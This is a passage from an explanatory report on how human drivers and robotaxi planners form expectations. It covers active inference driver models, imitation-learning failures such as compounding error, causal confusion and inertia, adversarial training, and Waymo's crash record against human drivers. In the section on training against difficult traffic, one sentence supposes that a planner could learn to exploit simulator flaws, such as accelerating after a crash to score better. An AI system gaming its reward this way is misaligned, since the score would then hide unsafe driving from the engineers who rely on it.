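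An overconfident agent is also slow to correct its overconfidence. An agent that looks every four seconds gets a quarter as many chances to discover its mistake as one that looks every second. When it does look and finds itself 0.8 metres off, it may not learn much, since under its model an error at least this large happens about one time in 20.

### Changing plan only after enough surprise

Engström and colleagues' 2023 model makes a new plan at every step, so it can't explain why people take a second or more to respond to danger. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, added a threshold. The modelled driver keeps its plan, extending it by one step at a time, until enough surprise has built up. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, write the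 rule as:

E_t = E_{t−1} + λε_t

ε_t = H × g_max − Σ g_τ

The plan has H steps, g_τ is the pragmatic value expected at step τ, and g_max is the highest value a step can have. The surprise ε_t is how far the current plan is expected to fall short of an ideal future. E_t is the running total of this surprise, and λ sets how quickly it grows. When E_t reaches the threshold, the driver searches for a completely new plan.

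In one of the 2025 simulations, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front one brakes hard. The driver behind needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, because the car ahead at first grows too slowly in the driver's view to notice. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2, for a total of 1.4 seconds. Over many such simulations, response times rose with the gap between the cars, as they do in human drivers, so a single figure like Green's 1.25 seconds can't fit every case of a braking car ahead.

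The model also has a prior that other drivers will follow the rules. It gives less weight to predicted paths on which another car behaves worse than it does now, for example by drifting out of its lane. Once a car has broken a rule, the model relaxes this assumption for that car. Without this prior, the modelled driver was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic because it had to allow for everything the other car could physically do.

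The researchers removed the prior to find out what it costs in an emergency:

- At an intersection, another car turned right on red without yielding. Without the prior, the driver reacted faster and avoided a collision in nearly every run, because it no longer waited for the other car to give way.
- On a two-way road, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane. Removing the prior made reactions slightly slower. The model now often predicted that the other car would carry on off the road before it became a danger, so surprise grew more slowly.

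In the second scenario, removing the prior led to fewer collisions when the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, but more when it only partly entered the lane. So whether an expectation of lawful behaviour delays a response depends on what the model would predict without it.

There is fairly good evidence that people behave like this model in these few scenarios. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's values by hand to fit the braking and oncoming-car scenarios, then tested it at the intersection without further changes. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of human drivers in a simulator. The human sample was small, with 26 first responses for each version of the scenario, and the scenario included only one other vehicle.

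The 2026 version adds signals for emotion and includes another example of lost trust. A driver with priority approaches an intersection at 10 m/s, expecting a car on the side road to obey a give-way sign. After three seconds, the other car would have to brake increasingly hard to stop, and the driver begins to doubt that it will. The driver brakes at five seconds, 20 metres after the doubt began. In one run the driver brakes in time to avoid a collision, but in another the driver brakes too late.

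These are all models of human drivers. Engström and colleagues suggest using them to simulate other road users, explain crashes and set benchmarks for autonomous vehicles. Several of the researchers work at Waymo, but their results do not show that a robotaxi's software works this way.

### Choosing which road users to forecast in detail

A robotaxi's cameras and lidar scan the road continuously, but its software can still do less work by spending less computing time on some road users, assuming that unseen areas are empty, relying on a map or keeping an old plan. Each of these savings depends on a prior, and each can fail in the same way as a driver's decision not to look.

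Detailed forecasts take a lot of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues' model uses 176 tokens to forecast one possible future for eight road users, so it needs 11,264 tokens for 64 futures. At a busy junction with 50 road users, it would need 70,400, and the number of pairs who might affect one another would rise from 28 to 1,225. Software can reduce this work by ranking road users by importance, forecasting the top ones in detail and assuming that the rest will keep their current speed and heading.

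The car has to rank objects before it makes detailed forecasts, so it must use measures that take less computation, such as distance, speed and object class. Uber's test car used a crude version of this shortcut when it treated every object classed as "other" as stationary. A car can easily rank a person standing at the kerb too low, because a forecast based on current speed predicts that they will stay there.

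It helps to rank road users by how much their actions could matter as well as by how likely those actions are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car ahead has a one in 20 chance of braking gently, with a harm of 1, and that a pedestrian has a one in 1,000 chance of stepping out, with a harm of 10,000. The car ahead is 50 times likelier to affect the plan, but its expected harm (probability times harm) is 0.05, compared with 10 for the pedestrian. Ranking by expected harm therefore puts the pedestrian first, unless the low-compute forecast gives stepping out a probability of zero.

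### Reasoning about what may be hidden

When a van blocks the view, a planner can treat the hidden area as empty, assign some probability to a person being there, or assume that someone is there. Treating the area as empty repeats the mistake of the modelled driver with the 0% belief. Engineers can implement the third option by adapting the verification method described earlier, which computes everywhere another car could physically reach. The computation then starts from an imaginary road user at the edge of the hidden area.

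If someone could step out at a point that becomes visible only d metres ahead, the car has to be slow enough to stop within that distance:

v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, t its response time and b its braking deceleration. With a response time of half a second and braking of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 21.7 metres to stop. If it will see the point only from 12 metres away, it must slow to about 7.1 m/s (26 km/h). If moving half a metre to the left lets it see the point from 16 metres, it can drive at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). This gives software the same reason to move left as the driver in Engström and colleagues' simulation, though the formula has no term for information.

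Some planning research explicitly includes the value of information. Engström and colleagues cite 2018 work by Sadigh and colleagues on planning for cars that coordinate with people, in which the car's actions also gather information about a human driver's internal state.

If the planner assumed that someone was behind every parked car, the freezing robot problem would return on most city streets, so it needs a prior for how often people step out from behind parked cars. Remote assistance wouldn't help, because a person can step out before an operator has time to answer.

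### Relying on a map

A map saves work by letting the software search for a mapped traffic light, for example, in a small part of the camera image instead of all of it. An outdated map creates the same problem that Martens and Fox created at their intersection. The camera may record the new sign correctly, but the car's response still depends on how much weight the software gives the map.

Suppose the map shows a stop sign, and one mapped sign in 1,000 is now gone. The camera misses one in 10 signs that are still there and never reports a sign that is gone. Each time the camera reports no sign, the odds that the sign is gone rise tenfold, starting from 1 to 999. After one such report, the probability that it is gone is only about 1%, so the software is right to trust the map. After three, the probability is about 50%, and after four it is 91%.

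This assumes the looks are independent, but four camera images taken within half a second usually aren't. If a lorry hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides it in the other three. Software that counted them as four separate pieces of evidence could calculate a 91% probability that the sign had gone when a lorry was blocking the view. One image taken after the car had moved far enough for the camera to see past the lorry would provide more information.

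### Keeping to a plan between updates

Planners usually compute a path several seconds ahead, and the car follows the beginning of it before the planner updates it. Staying close to the previous plan saves computation and keeps the car from wavering between two equally good ways around an obstacle, but it relies on the forecasts behind that plan still being right.

A short delay in braking can make a crash much more likely. De Winter and colleagues had 12 people in a simulator follow another car at 60 mph with a gap of 13.4 metres. When the car ahead braked hard without brake lights, they hit it in 30% of trials. When the screens also went blank for 0.4 seconds and the drivers had to wait for the picture to return before braking, they hit it in 67%. They couldn't make up for the lost time because they were already braking as hard as the car allowed.

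But constant replanning isn't always safer. When Schumann and colleagues removed the surprise threshold, so that the modelled driver made a new plan at every step, it avoided every collision with the car that turned right without stopping. It did much worse when an oncoming car partly entered its lane. The driver braked early, before it was clear which side would be free, and stopped completely. By the time the other car's path became clear, the driver could no longer steer out of the way.

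The form of the threshold also affects when the car replans. Suppose the old plan falls short of a new one by 1 unit at every 0.2-second step. A planner that adds up the shortfall and replans at 6 units will do so after 1.2 seconds, or after 0.4 seconds if the shortfall is 3 units per step. A planner that keeps no running total and switches only when a new plan is at least 2 units better at that moment would react to the 3-unit shortfall at once, but it would keep the old plan indefinitely if the shortfall never exceeded 1 unit.

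## Why does a learned planner keep to a familiar pattern when it no longer fits?

A learned planner has learned what recorded drivers did in the situations they met, and it may get those situations right for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. So it can compute a new path several times a second and still produce the same kind of path each time. Researchers identified most of the causes before 2025, often with small models in games and simulators. A 2025 study found several of them in one of the best learned planners of its kind.

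### How small errors grow

A planner's mistakes change its next input, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph doesn't affect the next one. If the planner steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image shows the road from a position the recorded driver never took. The planner is more likely to make another error there, which takes the car further from anything in its training data, a process researchers call compounding error.

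The standard bound on the damage dates from 2010 and applies to behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a model trains only on recordings of an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as:

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a drive of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps (10 seconds at 10 decisions a second), the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10. So a model that matches the recordings 99.9% of the time could still get 10 steps in 100 wrong on average. Over 200 steps, the extra cost can reach 40.

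If the chance of an error averages 0.1% per step over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps reaches 10 only when all the risk falls on the first step and the car never recovers. The first step then has a 10% chance of an error, and an error there makes all 100 steps wrong. If the risk is spread evenly and the car still never recovers, the expected number is about 4.9. If the car recovers after each wrong step, it is only 0.1.

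The total extra cost depends heavily on how easily a mistake can be corrected. Ross and colleagues also show that if the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. But ε here is the error rate in the states that the model itself reaches, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

The problem appeared in experiments with a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A simple model learned to steer from a human player's laps. Training on more laps did not reduce its falls, because most laps were very similar and didn't teach it to recover from its mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a model trained the same way often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it imitated always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no examples of what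 to do right beside an obstacle.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that an imitator's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow with the square of the horizon, T. The paper analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which token-based forecasters also use. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the model uses the same weights at every step, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward also has a fixed range however long the task is, the shortfall need not grow at all. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator do worse relative to the expert.

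These results assume that the model could in principle represent the expert exactly. This assumption fails if, for example, the expert slows because a pedestrian is looking at a phone, but the model's inputs don't include where pedestrians are looking. Foster and colleagues also prove that error can again grow with the square of the horizon when the expert's behaviour is partly random.

Imitation is harder still when actions vary continuously, as steering and acceleration do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of time steps, even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away. The proof uses two systems that the model can't distinguish using the recordings. The right corrections for one system make the other unstable, so a model that imitates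 the expert closely will destabilise one of them.

In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further from the expert. A diffusion model drifted less, and it did better still when it carried out four or eight actions before taking a new observation. So keeping to a plan between updates can limit compounding error, though it can also delay braking. Sending no control signal led to larger errors at first but eventually to smaller ones than any learned model, because the system settled by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues built this system to be difficult, so the result shows what can happen rather than what usually happens in a car. They also prove that cloning works well if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

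### When extra information makes driving worse

In an unfamiliar state, a car's behaviour depends on which cues its planner has learned to use. Causal confusion occurs when an imitation learner picks up a shortcut instead of the real cause of the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined driving models. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings well, but the first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car brakes.

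Training rewards a planner for repeating its previous action because a driver's actions rarely change from one step to the next. For example, if a driver brakes five times in 1,000 recorded steps, for 10 steps each time, the driver switches between braking and not braking only 10 times. A model that always repeats the previous action is therefore right in 99% of steps, but if it drives the car, it never starts to brake. Testing it on more recordings won't reveal the fault, because the previous action predicts the next one just as well there.

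de Haan and colleagues tested the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the model with the number was better at predicting the expert's actions in new recordings but scored worse when it played.

They also cite another team's driving experiment in the video game GTA V, which compared models with and without a history of the car's own positions:

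| Model's input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The model with the history made better predictions but drove worse. The margins on interventions and collisions overlap, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A history does contain useful information, though, such as whether a cyclist now behind a van was there a second ago.

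### The stopped car that stays stopped

A car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded 10 times a second, produces about 300 examples of a stationary car, and the driver pulls away in only one of them. A model can therefore do very well on the recordings by learning that a car with a speed of zero stays still. When that model drives a car and stops at a light, the zero speed leads it to keep the car still, so the speed is zero again at the next step.

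*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) named this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The model received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. A drive counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

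In a comparison of models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data, as one would expect if the extra hours mostly repeat common behaviour. The 10-hour models did best in most conditions. All the training data came from one small simulated town, so the result may not hold for a fleet's much more varied recordings.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive, though some cars still failed to restart. The added task trains the image-processing layers to detect visual signs of whether the car should be moving, such as free space or a green light. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

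Four years later, *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reported that an extra training loss for the choice between stopping and going almost eliminated time-outs on the same benchmark, though a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. The paper notes that in busier traffic, the movement of other vehicles can get a stopped car going again. This raises the success rate, but a car that starts because other vehicles do may still be ignoring the light.

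The data don't fully determine which habit a planner learns. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models on the same recordings and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. One model collided with other vehicles more often, while the other stopped a lot, even when there was no threat, and ran out of time more often.

### Planning from the car's own speed

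A moving car can also rely too much on its current motion. Many end-to-end models receive the ego status, which includes the car's speed, acceleration and turning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much of these models' success on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, came from this information. They built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the ego status and a driving command, with no images, and compared it with two well-known end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD. The figures are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds:

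| Planner | Distance from recorded path (m) | Collisions with road users and obstacles (%) | Collisions with the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD, with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

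The network without images did about as well as the models with cameras on the two usual measures, distance and collisions with road users and obstacles. This is mainly because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so its current motion is a good guide to the next three seconds. The models differ more in collisions with the road edge, a measure that Li and colleagues added, because a path that follows the car's current motion can run off the road in a bend.

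The researchers also replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. The model could no longer detect anything, but its plans were almost as accurate as before. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, the plans became wildly impractical. So VAD had learned to use its cameras to detect objects but relied far more on its speed to plan its path.

A low error in this kind of open-loop test is therefore poor evidence that a planner responds to the road. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing is still useful because it is efficient and the main problem is the choice of test data and measures. A comparison in *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) supports this, using NAVSIM, a benchmark whose score includes collisions, staying on the road and driving in the intended direction. A network given only the ego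 status scores 65.6, compared with 83.4 for UniAD and 20.6 for driving at a constant velocity. Better measures can expose a planner that ignores its surroundings, but an open-loop test still can't show how errors compound as the car drives.

### Changing one object at a time

Finding out which cue an end-to-end model is using is hard, because moving a single traffic cone means editing every camera image. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids this problem by using a privileged planner that takes a list of objects and a simple road map as input, so researchers can move, add or delete an object by changing the list.

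PlanT 2.0 learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program, from about 500,000 examples recorded in CARLA. It is a strong planner for the field, with a driving score of 92.4 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite. But the edits exposed several shortcuts.

One set of edits involved roadworks. In training, the roadworks blocked the car's own lane, and the expert always drove around them. When the researchers moved them to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in front of the car. It also changed its path when they were to the right of the lane. When the researchers left the warning sign in the car's lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner drove straight at the sign. It had learned to react to cones rather than to whatever blocked its way.

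The car's position also mattered. At a moderate distance from the roadworks, the planner chose a good path around them. When the car was closer, it needed to turn more sharply, but the planner produced much the same gradual lane change, which led to a collision. PDM-Lite changes lanes in almost the same way every time, and Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the planner had mostly memorised its paths.

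The planner also used the car's own angle as a cue that the road was clear. PDM-Lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the road is clear, and the dataset contains only successful drives, so a car that has begun to turn out in the training data always has a clear road ahead. The researchers rotated the car by hand in four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass. When the rotation reached about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though the oncoming cars were on the planner's list of objects.

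A scene with a parked car shows how such a shortcut can lead to a crash:

1. In CARLA, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle at a moment that depends on the ego vehicle's speed.
2. The planner has learned to brake before the parked car moves, apparently because it recognises the arrangement of parked cars.
3. Braking early delays the moment when the parked car pulls out, so the ego vehicle gets closer to it than it ever did in training.
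4. At less than six metres, the planner stops braking and plans to drive at 36 km/h, which causes a collision.

This failure combines compounding error with causal confusion. An early reaction to a misleading cue takes the car into an unfamiliar state, where the planner goes back to normal driving. It also did this after crashes, which its training data did not contain. In many cases it kept accelerating and hit something again.

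Another test roughly indicates how much the planner depends on familiar places. Its score on CARLA's long validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the researchers excluded the town containing those routes from its training data. But that town had supplied almost 40% of the original data, so the model trained without it also learned from less varied driving.

Gerstenecker and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to camera-based models trained in CARLA, because most of the faults come from the data and the expert. They are less sure that the findings apply beyond CARLA. Human drivers change lanes in many ways and sometimes start to pass, then pull back, so a planner trained on them would be less likely to infer from the car's angle that the road is clear.

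### Failures in ordinary scenes

If planners rely on shortcuts, they should sometimes fail in scenes that a person would find easy. Sural and Rajkumar write that end-to-end models can be surprisingly brittle in common situations that even rule-based systems handle. They tested DiffusionDrive, a leading diffusion planner, on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. It averaged 88.1 but scored zero in 653 scenes, or 5.4%. A planner scores zero when its planned path hits a moving object, leaves the permitted road area or departs badly from the intended direction, for example by going straight when instructed to turn right.

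These figures don't show how many of the 653 scenes were common, because Sural and Rajkumar did not sort them by how often such situations occur. They also say that failures typically appear in the long tail of rare situations. The edits to PlanT 2.0 are more direct evidence, because its training included roadworks and a change of position was still enough to make it fail.

DriveSafer, Sural and Rajkumar's method, adds penalties during training for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly. While the car is driving, it also varies the best plan, changing heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, then picks the safest path according to the map and the predicted positions of other road users. Zero scores fell from 653 to 340, and cases of leaving the road area from 448 to 154.

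Scoring candidate paths for safety can filter out a bad plan, but it doesn't correct the reason the planner produced it. The score can rule out a path that runs onto the pavement, whatever cue led to that path. But it relies on an accurate map, and on forecasts that may contain the same wrong expectation as the plan. If every candidate path depends on an oncoming driver giving way, and the forecast predicts that the driver will, the safety score won't reveal the danger.

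### Adding the missing corrections

The most direct answer to compounding error is to show the planner how to recover. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train on all of it and repeat.

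In the racing game, with about 1,000 examples per training round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. Ordinary cloning did not improve when given the same amount of data.

On a public road, step 2 means letting an imperfect planner make mistakes in traffic. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a half-trained model would reach. A simulator avoids the danger, and a program can act as the expert, but the planner may then learn the program's habits, as PlanT 2.0 did.

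Engineers can also shift or rotate the car in existing recordings and train the planner to return to the path. PlanT 2.0's training included such changes, which weakened the link between the car's angle and its planned speed but did not remove it at large angles. Simchowitz and colleagues' result on widely spread data gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from this training.

It is less clear how much interactive training helps in general. Foster and colleagues prove that it has no guaranteed advantage over cloning with the logarithmic loss without further assumptions about the planners that training can choose from, although they think it probably helps in practice. Interactive training also corrects the planner only in states it reaches during training. If no training route contains a road blocked by lorries, the expert cannot show that the car should wait.

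### Hiding the misleading cue

If causal confusion is the problem, a different remedy is to keep the misleading information from the planner. The simplest way is to leave out the history or the speed, or to blank those inputs at random during training so that the model can't depend on them.

de Haan and colleagues tried to find out which inputs to hide. If a scene consists of n separate factors, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations. They trained one network on randomly chosen combinations, then looked for the right one by letting the network act and scoring the results, or by asking an expert about states where the combinations disagreed. They report that this took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger.

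*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the earlier method was demonstrated only in simplified settings, with the misleading cue added deliberately. Its own method needs only recordings because it targets a cue known in advance, the previous action, but for the same reason it deals with only that cue.

PlanT 2.0 shows that withholding an input from a planner can introduce errors. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out the car's current speed because, in early tests, including it did more harm through causal confusion than good, so the planner has to infer the speed. When they raised the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner apparently inferred from the higher limit that the car was moving faster and needed a longer braking distance. A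 slow-moving car might therefore stop braking, or even speed up, to match the familiar pattern.

Hiding the speed did not prevent shortcuts either. The planner could still infer from the car's angle that the expert had decided to pass. Engineers could remove that cue only by hiding the car's orientation in its lane, which the planner needs for steering.

### Training against difficult traffic

Closed-loop training, such as the reinforcement learning that Waymo uses, partly solves both problems. The planner learns from states that it reaches itself, and it gets no reward for repeating its last action if the car makes no progress. But the other road users in the simulation usually behave like those in the recordings, so the planner still gets little practice with rare behaviour.

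Self-play tries to supply that practice by training road users that make trouble for the planner. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) generates these attackers with the same model that normally predicts traffic. The researchers add a label marking each road user as an ordinary driver or an attacker, and train the model so that the attackers make the planner do badly. The method chooses one attacker in each scene and adds a second only if the pair is predicted to do more damage.

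The method measures each attacker's contribution by replaying the scene without it. Suppose the planner scores 0.9 in ordinary traffic, 0.8 when one car brakes sharply ahead, 0.9 when another blocks the next lane, and 0.3 when both happen at once. The blocking car doesn't lower the score by itself, but removing it from the pair raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, so training counts its contribution as 0.5.

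The researchers then freeze the attackers and train the planner against them. They compare its score with the original planner's under the same attack and give extra weight to the worst cases. Because training on attacks can make a planner too cautious in normal traffic, they also limit how much its choices can differ from the original planner's. Nie and colleagues report competitive results on the closed-loop benchmarks nuPlan and InterPlan, in ordinary and difficult traffic.

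The method trains the attackers for only one round, against the original planner, so they never adapt to weaknesses that the new planner acquires. More rounds might expose these weaknesses, but training two large models against each other is notoriously unstable. A planner can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulator. In CARLA, for example, a car that keeps accelerating after a crash can sometimes get clear and finish its route with a better score, so a planner trained on that score could learn to do this.

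The attackers also use the same vocabulary of movements as ordinary traffic. They can combine these movements in ways that are rare in the recordings, such as a sudden cut-in while another car blocks the way out, but they can't produce a movement outside it. They don't add new kinds of object or change the road either, so this training gives the planner no practice with a fallen tree or a flooded underpass.

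## What can road miles and simulation show about rare situations?

A planner that has learned shortcuts may still drive well on most days, so the harm it does depends on how often its faults lead to crashes. Waymo provides the best data on this because it reports its driverless cars' crashes and also publishes their mileage. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

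### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo makes three choices to bring the two sides into line:

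- Place: crash rates vary a lot within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the human rate in the areas where its cars drive most.
- Unreported crashes: about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.
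- Counting: the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes on both sides, because dividing the number of crashes by everyone's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. With so small a count, random variation alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. Waymo's earlier edition, through December 2025, gave a 92% reduction over 170.7 million miles, which also implies three crashes. The figure improved because the later edition added 100 million miles but no confirmed crashes of this severity. Waymo lists a severe crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the count could still rise.

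Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent paper covers 56.7 million miles, over which Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Outsiders have to rely on Waymo for the mileage, but they can check the crash counts because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, requires companies to report crashes and publishes the reports.

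Insurance claims are a second measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, they were 86% and 90% lower.

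### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read each description and kept the 159 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

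On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%). The judgements were subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each. The work is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review.

The results differ sharply by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures count different crashes, but the choice of benchmark probably also contributes to the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, for the IIHS benchmark, while Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the streets its cars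 use.

Analysts questioning the comparison have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS sample, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymos were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes.

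Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average human driver does not make a car safe, since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Even so, analyses of police reports, insurance claims and airbag deployments give strong, consistent evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do in ordinary city driving.

This evidence does not extend to Waymo's competitors, which don't publish comparable mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among all the companies that file reports, but this comparison can't show how often any company's cars crash.

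### What mileage cannot establish

Suppose some kind of event happens at a constant rate of r per mile, and each event is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in n miles is:

P(none) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If cars drive 170.7 million miles without a particular type of event, its true rate could still be as high as one per 57 million miles. After 271.3 million miles without one, the rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so an event that occurs once per 90 million miles would happen about twice a year.

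Waymo considers its 271.3 million miles too few for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would bring about six. Waymo has had at least one. In a September 2025 crash listed in the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Over the same distance, a fleet with the human rate would have at most one fatal crash about 2% of the time and at most two about 6% of the time, so a single extra crash could decide whether Waymo's difference from human drivers was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

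Mileage also accumulates over many versions of the software. A version that has been on the road for four weeks has covered about 14 million miles, so an event that has not yet happened could still occur as often as once every 4.7 million miles. Earlier versions provide some evidence about the new one, but an update can introduce a fault that none of them had.

The formula also assumes independence, which fails when many cars run the same software. Human drivers caught in a flash flood make different decisions, and some turn back. A thousand robotaxis with the same weights may all treat the water as a wet road, in which case their thousand encounters amount to little more than one test of the software. If each flood counts as one test, then after three floods without trouble, the 95% upper bound on the chance of trouble in the next is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. After ten, it is still 26%.

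An average can hide poor performance in a rare setting even when the fleet has met that setting many times. Suppose, using invented figures, that one mile in 10,000 includes a lane closed in an unusual way, and that Waymo's cars have 10 times as many injury crashes per mile there as human drivers have on average. The fleet would have driven about 27,000 such miles and had one injury crash. That crash would barely change the overall reduction, since the fleet's total is about 183 injury crashes against a benchmark of 1,024.

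Waymo's 11 crash types don't show how its cars handle unfamiliar situations, because they sort crashes by the kind of collision, such as head-on or single-vehicle. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, since police records omit such vehicles too. Incidents without a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, don't appear in it either. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although, according to the Arizona Daily Star, the federal data contained no crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

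### Testing what the cars have not met

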